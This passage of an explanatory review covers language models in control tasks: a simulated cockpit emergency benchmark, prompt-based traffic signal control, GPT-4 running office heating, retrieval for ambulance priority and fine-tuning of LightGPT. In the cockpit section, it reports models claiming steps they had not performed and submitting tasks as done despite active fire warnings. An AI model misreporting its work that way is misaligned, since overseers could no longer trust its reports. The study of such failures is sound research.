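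### What models represent but do not write

A model may also have worked out more than its written reasons show. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' statements about an opponent in strategic games with the output of probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the opponent's strategy much better than the models' statements did. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between what it tracked and what it reported mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. The study also found that the link between the models' internal information and the actions they chose was weak.

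*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from small maps described in text, where some failures happened even though the model had the information it needed. When the researchers took the reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another and forced the model to act, the action followed the inserted reasoning. The slot-machine game that Schmied and colleagues print fits this finding, although the model appeared to ignore its own reasoning. Its written conclusion was to press green, and it pressed green. The mistake came earlier, between the list of scores and the conclusion, so at least in that case, a system that compared the action only with the model's final sentence would have found nothing wrong.

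Another symptom is looping, which *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes as a model returning to earlier states or repeating earlier actions even when new information should have changed its next move. The study probes whether a model internally represents the value of a better action while it takes a worse one. If it does, adding the same information to the prompt may change little.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

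The cockpit simulation by Yuan and colleagues includes the last two stages, executing and verifying, which the slot-machine game barely tests. It covers two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, with 73 emergency tasks and 259 safety constraints, all based on the manufacturers' handbooks.

Besides the instruments and controls, the simulation has hidden variables, such as whether the engine is running or on fire. These change only after the model has carried out the necessary steps, so it can't put out a fire just by saying the fire is out. A run ends when the model submits or has used 48 turns.

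Each task has goals for the final state of the aircraft, some of them critical. If the model misses a critical goal, its outcome score is 0. Otherwise the score is the fraction of goals it met. A run succeeds only if this score is 1 and the model broke no safety constraint. For example, a model that met nine of ten goals, including all the critical ones, would score 0.9, but the run would still fail.

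The table shows the best of the 12 models and the four whose failures Yuan and colleagues later examined.

| Model | Success rate | Mean outcome score | Runs without a violation | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.973 | 0.534 |
| qwen3.7-max | 0.589 | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.507 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.461 | 0.777 | 0.968 | 0.288 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.283 | 0.746 | 0.863 | 0.123 |
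| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.123 | 0.493 | 0.799 | 0.027 |

Kimi-K2.6 showed a typical pattern, meeting most goals on average but completing barely a quarter of its runs. Of the 1,604 failed runs across all 12 models, 67% met every critical goal but missed at least one other goal, and 32% missed a critical goal. The other 20 runs, about 1%, met every goal but broke a safety constraint, so removing the safety requirement would have raised the overall success rate only from 39.0% to 39.7%. The models broke safety constraints in 296 runs, but they usually missed at least one goal in those runs too.

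Knowing about aviation was not enough to succeed in the cockpit. Yuan and colleagues gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions, and the scores ranged from 74% to 89%. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about as well as deepseek-v4-pro, but its success rate in the cockpit was 0.187, less than half of deepseek-v4-pro's.

### One switch, two opposite mistakes

An electrical fire in the Cessna was the hardest of the emergencies with many tasks. Nine of the 12 models never completed any of its ten tasks, while GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 47% of its runs. To put the fire out, the pilot must switch off the standby battery and main power, close the vents, turn off cabin heat and air, use the extinguisher, and switch off the avionics and other electrical equipment.

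In one run, deepseek-v4-pro did all of this except switch off the standby battery, which it reasoned should probably stay armed for normal operation. The fire warning therefore stayed on and appeared in all five of the model's later checks. The model supposed that the light might stay on until it reset the system. It then opened the vents and restored power, which the handbook forbids while a fire is burning. Its mistake in recalling the procedure had led it to submit the task as finished without verifying the result.

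In another run, the same model made the opposite mistake with the same switch. The handbook says to arm the standby battery again when restoring power after the fire is out. The model left it off because it "was part of the electrical fire procedure". Yuan and colleagues call such cases, where the model gives a plausible reason for departing from the handbook, reasoned deviations.

This is one of six labels that Yuan and colleagues assigned after reading all 557 failed runs from the four models below GPT-5.6-sol in the table. A run can have more than one label, as the first standby-battery run does, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

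| Label | What happened | Stage | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the observed state | The model drew a conclusion that contradicted the instruments or instructions | Read | Below 39.1% |
| Missing critical steps | The model never performed or mentioned a required step in any run of that type of emergency | Recall | Below 39.1% |
| Reasoned deviation | The model gave a reason for departing from the handbook | Recall | 39.1% |
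| Execution drift | The model planned a step and skipped it, or claimed a step it had not done | Execute | Below 39.1% |
| Inconsistent execution | The model skipped a step it had done in another run, or undid a correct setting, without giving a reason | Execute | 54.4% |
| Acting against feedback | The model read that a requirement was unmet or a danger remained, and carried on or submitted anyway | Verify | Below 39.1% |

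The stages are not always clearly separate. In one run, qwen3.7-max read the fire warning and submitted on the next turn, which is a failure to verify. Elsewhere it mistook an active fire warning for one left over from a fire that was already out, a misreading that had the same effect.

The repeated runs support the inconsistency label, since the models could evidently perform many of the steps they left out but did not do so reliably. For each step a model left out, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had performed that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. Across the 12 models, the share of omitted steps performed in another run ranged from 44% to 89%. It was 88% for GPT-5.6-sol, though that model left out few steps.

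Better models made fewer unexplained mistakes, but they acted on wrong reasons about as often. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, there were 526, 241, 109 and 114 missed goals and broken constraints with no stated reason. The number with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164.

Several models also acted on the same wrong reasons. When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three of the four closed the cowl flap, a vent in the engine cover, to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. During an electrical fault on the Cessna, all four left the first avionics switch on because they needed the radios, although the handbook says to turn it off. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks where such shared reasons appeared, compared with 80% on 20 tasks that were equally difficult for weaker models.

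### Which failures a better prompt might fix

The reasoned deviations look most like missing knowledge. The models followed general ideas that make sense for many fires or faults but not for these aircraft, and the handbook contradicts those ideas. Including the relevant page in the prompt would give the model the right step and a reason to distrust its own guess. The same applies to steps that a model never mentioned in any run, and to some misread instruments. A sentence saying that the fire light goes out only when the fire does would have contradicted qwen3.7-max's explanation. Yuan and colleagues deliberately left out the handbook text, so their results don't show how much it would help.

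Advice in the prompt might also correct some of the stock-control mistakes, since Deb and Krishnan gave the models the rules but no strategy. Telling the model to keep ordering while the port is congested would address Claude Sonnet 5's mistake, but it could make things worse for a model that already orders too much, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

Missing knowledge explains inconsistent execution less well, because the model had performed the same step in another run. A checklist in the prompt could still help, since the model would no longer have to recall every step, but it would have to follow the list each time. These models were inconsistent even though their prompt told them to submit only after completing every step and warned that normal readings alone did not mean the procedure was finished. The small traffic models in Lai and colleagues' test had likewise failed to apply a simple rule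 they had been given.

When a model has just read an active fire warning and acts against it, a lack of knowledge seems an even less likely explanation. Software could block the model from submitting until the warning clears. When the rule is known, as in the slot-machine game, software can also do the calculation, but it would have to take the action too, because the model could still receive the right score and press the wrong button.

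These conclusions depend partly on the reasons the models wrote, which may not be the real causes of their actions. Rerunning the same cockpit tasks with the handbook in the prompt would test the conclusions more directly. If missing knowledge causes the reasoned deviations, they should become much rarer, while the unexplained omissions should change less.

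## Writing domain knowledge into the prompt

When a model lacks domain knowledge, an engineer can write it into the prompt. This takes no training data, and anyone can read what the engineer has added. The addition might be a rule of good practice, a description of the site, worked examples, or text that software looks up while the system runs.

### What the traffic rule changes

The commonsense prompt that Lai and colleagues wrote for traffic signals tells the model to favour long queues and to treat distant vehicles as not urgent. In effect, this advice settles how much a moving vehicle should count compared with a queued one. Suppose a controller gave each phase this score:

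score = queued vehicles + β × approaching vehicles

In the example state from the first section, the north-south left turns score 7 + 3β, east-west through traffic scores 5 + 5β, and north-south through traffic scores 2 + 7β. The left turns score highest when β is below 1, east-west through traffic when β is between 1 and 1.5, and north-south through traffic when β is above 1.5. The advice therefore changes this decision only for a controller that would otherwise count a moving vehicle for more than a stationary one (β above 1). GPT-4 chose the same phase with and without the advice. The two Llama-2 models still chose north-south through traffic with the advice, as a controller with β above 1.5 would.

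### GPT-4 as the author of the controller

In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Lai and colleagues compared prompts by having GPT-4 write the control policy as code, which then chose the phases. The table gives average travel times in seconds. Its last row, from the revised version, gives the result when GPT-4 chose every phase itself.

| Controller | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 |
|---|---|---|
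| Max-pressure | 281.58 | 325.33 |
| GPT-4's program, plain prompt | 282.21 | 337.85 |
| GPT-4's program, commonsense prompt | 276.17 | 313.68 |
| GPT-4 choosing each phase, commonsense prompt | 275.26 | 318.71 |

The advice shortened trips by 2% on Jinan 1 and 7% on Hangzhou 1. On all five traffic flows, trips under GPT-4's program went from longer than under max-pressure to shorter once the advice was added. But average waiting time remained longer than under max-pressure on every flow.

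Even the program GPT-4 wrote from the plain prompt was a reasonable controller, achieving 97% of the commonsense program's improvement over fixed timing on Jinan 1 and 92% on Hangzhou 1. GPT-4 evidently had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the advice refined it.

The table in the first version has no plain-prompt row for GPT-4 choosing each phase directly, so it doesn't show how much the advice helps in that case. The benefit could be larger or smaller than it is for a program, which applies its formula the same way every time, because a model that makes each choice afresh can miscount or choose inconsistently.

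### Other hints: waiting times and the roads ahead

Another of the prompts addresses the long waits. It adds each lane's average waiting time to the vehicle counts and asks GPT-4 to forecast how much waiting would build up if the lane stayed red for the next 30 seconds. For a lane with n queued vehicles that have already waited w seconds on average, and m vehicles close enough to arrive during the phase, the forecast is:

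W = n(w + 30) + 30m

The controller adds the forecasts for the two lanes in each phase and gives the green to the phase with the largest total. In the example state, four vehicles in the northern left-turn lane have waited 76 seconds on average, and three in the southern one have waited 96. With two more vehicles arriving, the forecast is 4 × 106 + 3 × 126 + 2 × 30 = 862 seconds, compared with 380 for the next-highest phase. GPT-4 calculated that a vehicle could travel 300 metres in 30 seconds, but then counted every vehicle between 267 and 533 metres away as arriving in time. This error did not change the choice of phase because the left-turn total was so much higher than the others.

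Under this rule, drivers count for more the longer they have waited. One who has waited 270 seconds adds 300 to the forecast, as much as ten drivers who have just stopped. On Jinan 1, the average wait under the wait-forecast program was 32.95 seconds, compared with 44.53 for max-pressure, but the average trip took 282.41 seconds, slightly longer than max-pressure's. The queue rule had the opposite trade-off. On the other four flows, the wait-forecast program beat max-pressure on both measures. Part of that success may come from better information, since the prompt supplies waiting times that the queue rule does not use.

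A further prompt adds vehicle counts for the roads leading away from the intersection, which max-pressure also takes into account. In the answer that Lai and colleagues print, GPT-4 chose the east-west through phase, with five queued vehicles, over the left turns from the north and south, with seven. It reasoned that the left-turning vehicles would enter congested roads. But those turns lead onto the eastern and western roads, which the east-west through traffic also enters and which were almost empty. GPT-4 had mistakenly considered the southern road, where it counted nine vehicles.

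### Does the model add anything to the rule?

The queue rule is nearly a complete controller by itself. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, ran this rule as a short program on the same five flows from Jinan and Hangzhou:

p̂ = argmax q(p)

Here q(p) is the total queue in the lanes of phase p, and p̂ is the phase that gets the green light. Averaged over the flows, the average travel time was 2.5% shorter than under the best earlier methods, and the largest reduction was 4.2%. Max-pressure was the main baseline because it had already beaten the four learned controllers it was compared with on these flows.

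When GPT-4 chose every phase with the rule in its prompt, its advantage over max-pressure averaged 1.8%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used 15-second decisions and Lai and colleagues used 30-second greens, but they provide no evidence that GPT-4 did better than the rule it was following. In the table above, GPT-4's program with the rule was one second slower than GPT-4 itself on Jinan 1 and five seconds faster on Hangzhou 1, so there is no obvious gain from calling the model every 35 seconds once the program exists.

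Small differences on these flows may not mean much. *SocialLight* (2023), which trains a network by reinforcement learning, attributes its modest gains in Jinan and Hangzhou to max-pressure already performing so well there that little room for improvement remains. It reports large gains in New York, so New York is a better place to test whether the language model contributes anything.

Longest-queue-first loses to max-pressure in New York. On the first traffic flow, the average trip took 1,198 seconds under longest-queue-first and 1,180 under max-pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that road length explains the difference between cities. If vehicles take several decisions to reach the next intersection, the current queue there is a poor guide to the queue they will meet, so subtracting it from the score doesn't help. Roads are 400 to 800 metres long in Jinan and Hangzhou but only 300 in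 New York. The explanation is plausible, although their own example of a road too long for max-pressure is also 300 metres long.

They also offer a proof that the rule keeps queues from growing without limit. The proof relies on the fact that a lane can hold only so many vehicles, which is true under any controller, so it is much weaker than the guarantee for max-pressure.

The New York results also include the best evidence that a model can do more than serve the longest queue. In *CoLLMLight*'s tests, described earlier, an untrained DeepSeek-R1-32B achieved a travel time 17% shorter than max-pressure's on the first New York flow. Serving the longest queue does worse than max-pressure on that network, so a model that only followed that rule should not have beaten max-pressure. This is not proof, because differences in the prompt or the simulation settings could explain some of the gap.

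A cleaner experiment would run the model and the short program on the same flows with the same green time, so that any time the model saved over the program would be its own contribution. Researchers could then replace the rule with a bad one, such as serving the shortest queue first. If the model only follows instructions, it should do about as badly as a program with the bad rule, but if it draws on its own knowledge, its score should stay close to the one it got with the plain prompt. Researchers could also use an irrelevant rule, perhaps about parking, to test whether the content of the advice matters, because any longer prompt might make the model reason more carefully.

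### GPT-4 at the controls of an office building

A set of experiments on heating and cooling comes close to the bad-rule test. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, had GPT-4 run the system in a simulated medium-sized office with the climate of International Falls, Minnesota. Each run lasted ten days, with one decision an hour. For every room, GPT-4 chose how far to open a valve for heating or cooling, and the target was 22°C. The reward at each step combines energy use and comfort:

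reward = (1 − average of |a|) + α × (1 − average of (t − 22)² / 22)

Here a is a room's valve setting, from −1 for full cooling to 1 for full heating, t is its temperature, and α sets the importance of comfort. If four rooms are at 21, 20, 23 and 19°C, the average squared error is 3.75, and the comfort part is 1 − 3.75/22 = 0.83. If the valves are half open on average, the energy part is 0.5. Because the formula averages over rooms, one cold room in a large building barely lowers the reward.

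Software turned the simulator's numbers into sentences for the prompt, which could also include a description of the building and climate, instructions, and examples of earlier decisions with their results. In heating mode, the instructions were to heat a room more the further it was below the target temperature, and less the further it was above. Engineers call this proportional control, and a program can do it with one multiplication per room.

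| Controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Model predictive control with the true future weather | 1.35 |
| GPT-4 with its four latest decisions as examples | 1.23 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 1.21 |
| GPT-4 with two recent decisions and six examples from other buildings and climates | 1.16 |
| GPT-4 with eight examples picked at random | 0.88 |
| Random actions | −26.72 |

Model predictive control uses a model of the building to plan several steps ahead. Song and colleagues gave it the actual outside temperatures for the next ten steps, so its score is an upper limit. The best version of GPT-4 matched the trained network to within 0.02, which is less than the variation between runs. The network had trained for 100 million steps, which would take more than 11,000 years in a real building at one step an hour. GPT-4 had no training on the task. Random actions are much easier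 to beat here than in traffic, because they leave rooms far from 22°C.

Song and colleagues also added or removed parts of the prompt one at a time:

| Part of the prompt | Reward without it | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding numbers to whole values | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Description of the building and climate | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Control instructions | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Control instructions, with the description already there | 1.12 | 1.07 |
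| Hand-designed comments on the examples | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4's own comments on the examples | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Four of GPT-4's recent decisions | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| Four expert examples from other buildings and climates | 1.01 | 0.86 |

The written control rule helped very little, and the reward was slightly lower with it when the prompt also contained the description of the building. Song and colleagues suggest that two instructions are too simple for the task and may sometimes mislead the model. Each setting had only five runs, so the small differences may also be due to chance. The description contains no advice on control but helped more, perhaps because it led GPT-4 to use information about heating offices from its training.

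The large gain from recent decisions is easier to explain, because each example probably came with comments in the hand-designed format. In that format, software compares every room with the target and states whether its setting should go up or down, so GPT-4 only had to decide by how much. The comments apply the same control rule to the building's latest readings. A thermostat or a simple proportional controller would work in a similar way, but Song and colleagues include neither among their baselines, so it is unclear, as with traffic, how much the model adds.

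The test with noisy weather has the same problem. When Song and colleagues added random errors to the outside temperature, the trained network's reward fell from 1.21 to 1.07, while GPT-4's fell only from 1.16 to 1.15. This is not necessarily evidence of robustness, because a proportional rule reads only the room temperatures and would not react to the outside temperature either.

The expert examples show that GPT-4 can follow bad advice. They came from networks trained for other buildings and climates, and with two such examples GPT-4's reward fell to 0.51, half its reward with no examples. Song and colleagues reason that good settings for one building can be wrong for another. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a test GPT-4 scored lower with expert examples from the target building and climate (1.09) than with examples from elsewhere (1.16). A trained network's settings may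 be hard to learn from, because nothing in the example explains them.

These results date from August 2023 and come from simulation only. A later section covers field trials in real offices.

### Looking up advice when an ambulance approaches

A fixed prompt contains the same advice in every situation. With retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of texts for passages that fit the current situation and adds them to the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, REG-TSC, that uses this method to help emergency vehicles through traffic.

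Before the system runs, a language model (GPT-4o Mini) reads past cases in which experts chose the traffic signals for an emergency vehicle, including the traffic before and after each choice. The model condenses the cases into short pieces of guidance, each with a situation, a recommended action and the intended effect. Software then converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

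When an emergency vehicle is at an intersection or due to pass through it, GPT-4o Mini writes a search query describing the situation. The software converts the query into numbers too, finds the piece of guidance with the most similar numbers, and adds it to the prompt. The controller then analyses the traffic, predicts when the vehicle will arrive and how long the queues will be, and chooses a phase. At other times, it skips the search and reasons more briefly.

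The controller is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Li and colleagues fine-tuned for traffic. They also tested general-purpose models in the same framework, with the same retrieval. The table shows the average waiting time of emergency vehicles, in seconds, on their own simulated road networks in Jinan, Hangzhou and the Yizhuang district of Beijing. These networks differ from those in the earlier tables.

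| Network and traffic | Fine-tuned, with retrieval and long reasoning | Fine-tuned, with neither | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, with both | GPT-4o Mini, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 1,710 vehicles | 11.83 | 29.50 | 369.67 | 103.33 |
| Jinan, 2,400 vehicles | 54.50 | 63.17 | 442.00 | 172.50 |
| Hangzhou, 1,740 vehicles | 28.83 | 110.83 | 287.33 | 81.33 |
| Hangzhou, 2,440 vehicles | 129.67 | 149.83 | 168.00 | 111.17 |
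| Yizhuang, 3,600 vehicles | 127.45 | 146.24 | 452.83 | 218.33 |
| Yizhuang, 8,000 vehicles | 132.17 | 180.83 | 615.17 | 264.67 |

Li and colleagues report that emergency vehicles waited 86% longer on average without the framework. Most of that increase comes from two of the six tests, where waits were 149% longer in the lighter Jinan traffic and 284% longer in the lighter Hangzhou traffic. In the other four tests, waits were 15% to 37% longer. Each test had only six emergency vehicles. The average difference of 82 seconds in Hangzhou totals about eight minutes across the six vehicles, so one badly delayed vehicle could have caused it.

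We don't know how much retrieval contributes on its own, because the version without the framework lacked both the retrieved guidance and the longer reasoning. Li and colleagues' printed example suggests that retrieval sometimes adds nothing. The retrieved guidance is to give a green light promptly to the lane with the emergency vehicle, but the fixed part of the prompt already gives such vehicles the highest priority. The ambulance's phase also has the longest queue, so the ordinary queue rule would lead to the same choice.

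In all six tests, emergency vehicles waited less under the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval than under the untrained version with it. The average waits were 113 and 389 seconds, respectively. Retrieval did not make up for the missing training in this small model. GPT-4o Mini, also untrained, did much better with the same framework, and in the heavier Hangzhou traffic, emergency vehicles waited less under it than under the complete REG-TSC.

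### Advice that a model ignores, lacks or should not follow

Written advice helps only if the model applies it. The small models in the earlier traffic tests had the queue rule in their prompts and still did worse than random switching on Hangzhou 1. The model also has to apply the advice to the right facts, as GPT-4's mistake about the southern road shows.

A rule covers only the situations its author thought of. The six rules in Li and colleagues' prompt cover queues, emergency vehicles, blocked roads ahead and lanes where vehicles have waited too long, but they give no way to choose between two ambulances arriving from conflicting directions. A model might contribute more than a short program in such a case, because an engineer would have to decide the program's answer beforehand. A later section covers evidence from unfamiliar conditions, including retrieval for road incidents.

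Advice can also be wrong. A sample prompt in the paper by Song and colleagues describes Buffalo, a city known for its snow, as hot and dry. They didn't test the effect of this error, but the expert examples show how much harm unsuitable guidance can cause. GPT-4's comments on its own examples also did harm, so asking a model to write the missing advice is risky.

The failures of small models in 2023 may be temporary if newer models follow instructions better. Two studies from 2026 give this some support. Three recent general-purpose models beat max-pressure on all five flows with Zhao and colleagues' more detailed prompt, and stronger models made fewer unexplained mistakes in Yuan and colleagues' cockpit simulation. Neither study varied the advice while keeping the model the same, so the improvement could also come from better knowledge or arithmetic.

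Models that followed prompts more closely would also follow bad advice more closely. A model that applied the queue rule perfectly would only match the short program. To do better, it would have to recognise when to depart from the rule. In the cockpit, however, the stronger models departed from the handbook for wrong reasons about as often as the weaker ones.

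## Fine-tuning a model to run traffic signals

Five small models had failed to apply the queue rule in their prompts. Lai and colleagues trained them on traffic decisions and named the new versions LightGPT. On Hangzhou 1, the average trip under Llama2-13B fell from 723 seconds to 311 after training.

### Copying GPT-4's best decisions

The training data come from GPT-4, which runs the simulated intersections with the commonsense prompt. For each decision, software records the prompt X, the written reasoning Y and the chosen phase a. Some of the decisions are poor, so Lai and colleagues filter them with a critic, a separate network that estimates how much future reward each phase will bring. They train the critic beforehand in the simulator by minimising this loss:

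critic loss = average of [R(o, a) + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]²

Here o is the observation (the vehicle counts), and R(o, a) is the reward for choosing phase a, such as the negative of the queue length. Q(o, a) is the critic's estimate of the total reward from that choice onwards. The next observation is o′, and the maximum is over the phases a′ available then. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

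Suppose ten vehicles are waiting, so the reward is −10. If γ is 0.8 and the best next phase has an estimate of −30, the estimate for the current phase should be −10 + 0.8 × (−30) = −34. If the critic outputs −40, it is off by 6, and this decision adds 36 to the sum of squared errors.

A decision by GPT-4 stays in the training set only if its phase has the critic's highest estimate:

keep (X, Y, a) only if a = argmax Q(o, a)

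The smaller model then learns to reproduce the remaining answers. This is imitation fine-tuning, in which a model copies the decisions of a teacher, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer:

imitation loss = −Σ log P(y_w | X, y_<w)

The answer consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The w-th token is y_w, everything before it is y_<w, and P is the probability the smaller model gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The sum covers GPT-4's reasoning as well as its choice. Most of the loss comes from the tokens in which GPT-4 lists and compares the counts, because the choice takes up only a few tokens at the end of a long answer.

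### Ranking four answers to the same prompt

After imitation, the model trains on its own answers. It writes four for each prompt, and the critic gives answer i the score q_i = Q(o, a_i), which depends only on the phase chosen. Lai and colleagues also compute how likely the model was to write each answer, averaged over the number of tokens |Y_i|:

p_i = (1 / |Y_i|) Σ log P(y_i,w | X, y_i,<w)

The ranking loss compares every pair of answers in which i has a higher score than j:

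ranking loss = log{1 + Σ [exp(p_j − p_i) + exp(2p* − 2β − p_i − p_j)]}

The first exponential is large when the model is more likely to write the worse answer, so reducing it moves probability towards the better one. The second exponential limits this shift, where p* is the lowest p among the answers that score higher than j, and β is a margin that the engineer sets.

With only two answers, p* equals p_i and the loss is lowest when p_i − p_j equals β. If β is 0.2, the loss is 0.98 when the two answers are equally likely, 0.97 when the gap is 0.2, and 1.16 when it is 1. Without this limit, training could keep making the worse answer less likely, even though much of its text may be good English and correct arithmetic. If all four answers choose the same phase, there are no pairs to compare and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

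Lai and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, with queue length as the reward. They report that it struggled to converge, and its travel time on Hangzhou 1 was 315 seconds. *OracleTSC* offers the explanation that most phase changes barely affect congestion and the effect of a good one may appear many steps later, which makes it hard to tell from the reward which decision earned it. A critic helps by immediately scoring each decision on its expected long-term result.

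*OracleTSC* argues against relying on a pretrained critic and keeps PPO. It subtracts a threshold from each reward, so that an action with a negligible benefit counts as bad, and adds a bonus when the model's repeated answers agree. Travel time was 75% lower with the trained Llama3-8B than with the untrained model. However, the method scores each decision by its own result without adding rewards from later decisions, so it gives up the long-term estimate that a critic provides.

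### Which stage produced the improvement

Lai and colleagues tested each stage of LightGPT's training on Hangzhou 1. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation without the filter | Imitation with the filter | Filtered imitation, then ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1124.84 | 788.93 | 331.32 | 328.11 |
| Qwen2-7B | 621.80 | 314.33 | 314.32 | 313.37 |
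| Llama2-7B | 973.50 | 316.43 | 315.94 | 314.24 |
| Llama3-8B | 1136.17 | 316.70 | 314.56 | 311.72 |
| Llama2-13B | 722.73 | 313.32 | 312.43 | 310.78 |

Imitation accounts for almost all of the improvement. For Llama2-13B, filtered imitation saved 410.30 seconds, or 99.6% of the total, and ranking saved the other 1.65. The four larger models also did well without the filter, which saved them at most about two seconds.

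The filter made a large difference only for Qwen2-0.5B. Without it, travel time was still longer than under random switching (621 seconds). Filtering cut travel time by more than half. A model this small may not learn well from a mixture of good and bad decisions, and the filtered set is more consistent. The table has only one result for each model, though, so a single failed training run could also explain the difference.

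All four larger models beat GPT-4's 318.71 seconds, even without the filter. A student model can outperform its teacher in this way if the teacher usually follows a good rule but sometimes makes mistakes. Most of the examples follow the rule, while the mistakes vary, so the student mainly learns the rule. This would also explain why a language model with no traffic training can improve so much from copying text. It can already compare numbers, and training on the examples makes it do so consistently.

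The 99.6% figure is high partly because the untrained model performed so badly. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had already come within 3% of max-pressure on Hangzhou 1 with their more detailed prompt. Training it to imitate 500 answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved 8 seconds, and reinforcement learning saved another 31. Imitation supplied only about a fifth of the improvement because the model could already follow the basic rule.

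### Large gains over the untrained model, small gains over a rule

The improvement looks much smaller next to other controllers on the same flow:

| Controller on Hangzhou 1 | Travel time (s) | Waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGPT from Qwen2-0.5B | 328.11 | 84.49 |
| Max-pressure | 325.33 | 49.60 |
| GPT-4 | 318.71 | 58.09 |
| LightGPT from Llama2-13B | 310.78 | 38.64 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 304.47 | 41.75 |

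On one traffic flow, fine-tuning Llama2-13B cut travel time by 57%, but travel time was still only 4.5% shorter than under max-pressure. On the other four flows, it was 2.1% to 4.9% shorter. The smallest LightGPT did worse than max-pressure on all five flows, though Lai and colleagues point out that it did better than the untrained Llama2-70B, a model 140 times its size.

The best LightGPT saved less than three seconds on Hangzhou 1 and about two on Jinan 1, compared with the short program that GPT-4 wrote from the commonsense prompt. An operator who only wanted shorter trips would have little reason to run a model with 13 billion weights.

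The case for fine-tuning is stronger on waiting times, which were GPT-4's weak point. LightGPT, fine-tuned from Llama2-13B, had shorter waits than GPT-4 on all five traffic flows, and a third shorter on Hangzhou 1. Its waits were also shorter than max-pressure's on three flows, but slightly longer on Jinan 2 and Jinan 3.

Advanced-CoLight, a network trained by reinforcement learning, exchanges information between neighbouring intersections. It had the shortest trips on both Hangzhou flows, while the Llama2-13B version of LightGPT was ahead by about a second or less on the three Jinan flows. When Lai and colleagues removed the exchange, LightGPT did better on both Hangzhou flows too. The second comparison is fair because both controllers have the same information, but a city that can connect its signals has no reason to run Advanced-CoLight without the exchange.

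### What LightGPT costs and how fast it answers

Training LightGPT cost about $153. Collecting GPT-4's answers cost $135.53, imitation training $11.60 and ranking $5.52. The budget doesn't list a cost for training the critic. Teacher answers have since become cheaper. Zhao and colleagues paid $9.10 for 3,000 calls to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The saving in operation is larger. For a city with 1,000 traffic lights, Lai and colleagues estimated annual costs of $16.8 million with GPT-4, about $449,000 with the 13B LightGPT and about $225,000 with the 8B version. Each light needs a decision every 35 seconds, or roughly 900,000 a year, so GPT-4 cost about 1.9 cents per decision and the 8B model about 0.025 cents. The GPT-4 figures use its price at the time of the study.

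| Model | Seconds for one intersection | Seconds for 20 intersections at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.60 | 12.95 |
| LightGPT from Llama2-13B | 3.53 | 6.62 |
| LightGPT from Llama3-8B | 2.52 | 4.69 |

Lai and colleagues calculate that a machine with four graphics processors could run the 8B model for 100 intersections. Working in groups of 20, it would get through all 100 in about 23 seconds, within the 35 seconds between decisions.

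Even LightGPT is too slow for controllers that update every second. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) argues that a conventional controller should propose the actions while the language model advises and explains, both because of this delay and because a model's answers may be inconsistent. Much of the delay comes from the written reasoning, which the model has to produce before it names a phase. A model that named only the phase would answer sooner, but operators would lose the explanation.

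### DGLight trains directly on the critic's scores

The ranking loss uses only the order of the critic's scores, so a phase that is slightly worse than another counts the same as one that is far worse. *DGLight*, a dissertation, criticises LightGPT for this and uses the scores themselves.

Its critic is a version of CoLight (the predecessor of Advanced-CoLight) that was trained only on Hangzhou 1 and then frozen. The language model starts as the 8B LightGPT, which has already been trained by imitation and ranking. At each intersection, it writes four answers. Software extracts the phase from each answer, the critic scores these phases, and the simulator carries out the one with the highest score. The software also saves the critic's scores for all four possible phases, so it can later score new answers to the same prompt without rerunning the simulator.

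Training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. In its usual form, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r_i is the critic's score for that answer's phase. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

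Suppose the intersection is in the state from the earlier example, with seven vehicles waiting to turn left from the north and south, and the critic gives the scores below. The scores are invented, and they are negative because the reward is −0.25 times the queue length.

| Answer | Phase chosen | Critic's score | Minus the mean (−9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North-south left turns | −8 | 1 | 0.82 |
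| 2 | North-south left turns | −8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | East-west through | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | North-south through | −11 | −2 | −1.63 |

The standard deviation is √((1 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4) = 1.22. Training makes the left-turn answers more likely and the north-south through answer much less likely. It doesn't push the east-west answer in either direction, because that answer's score equals the average.

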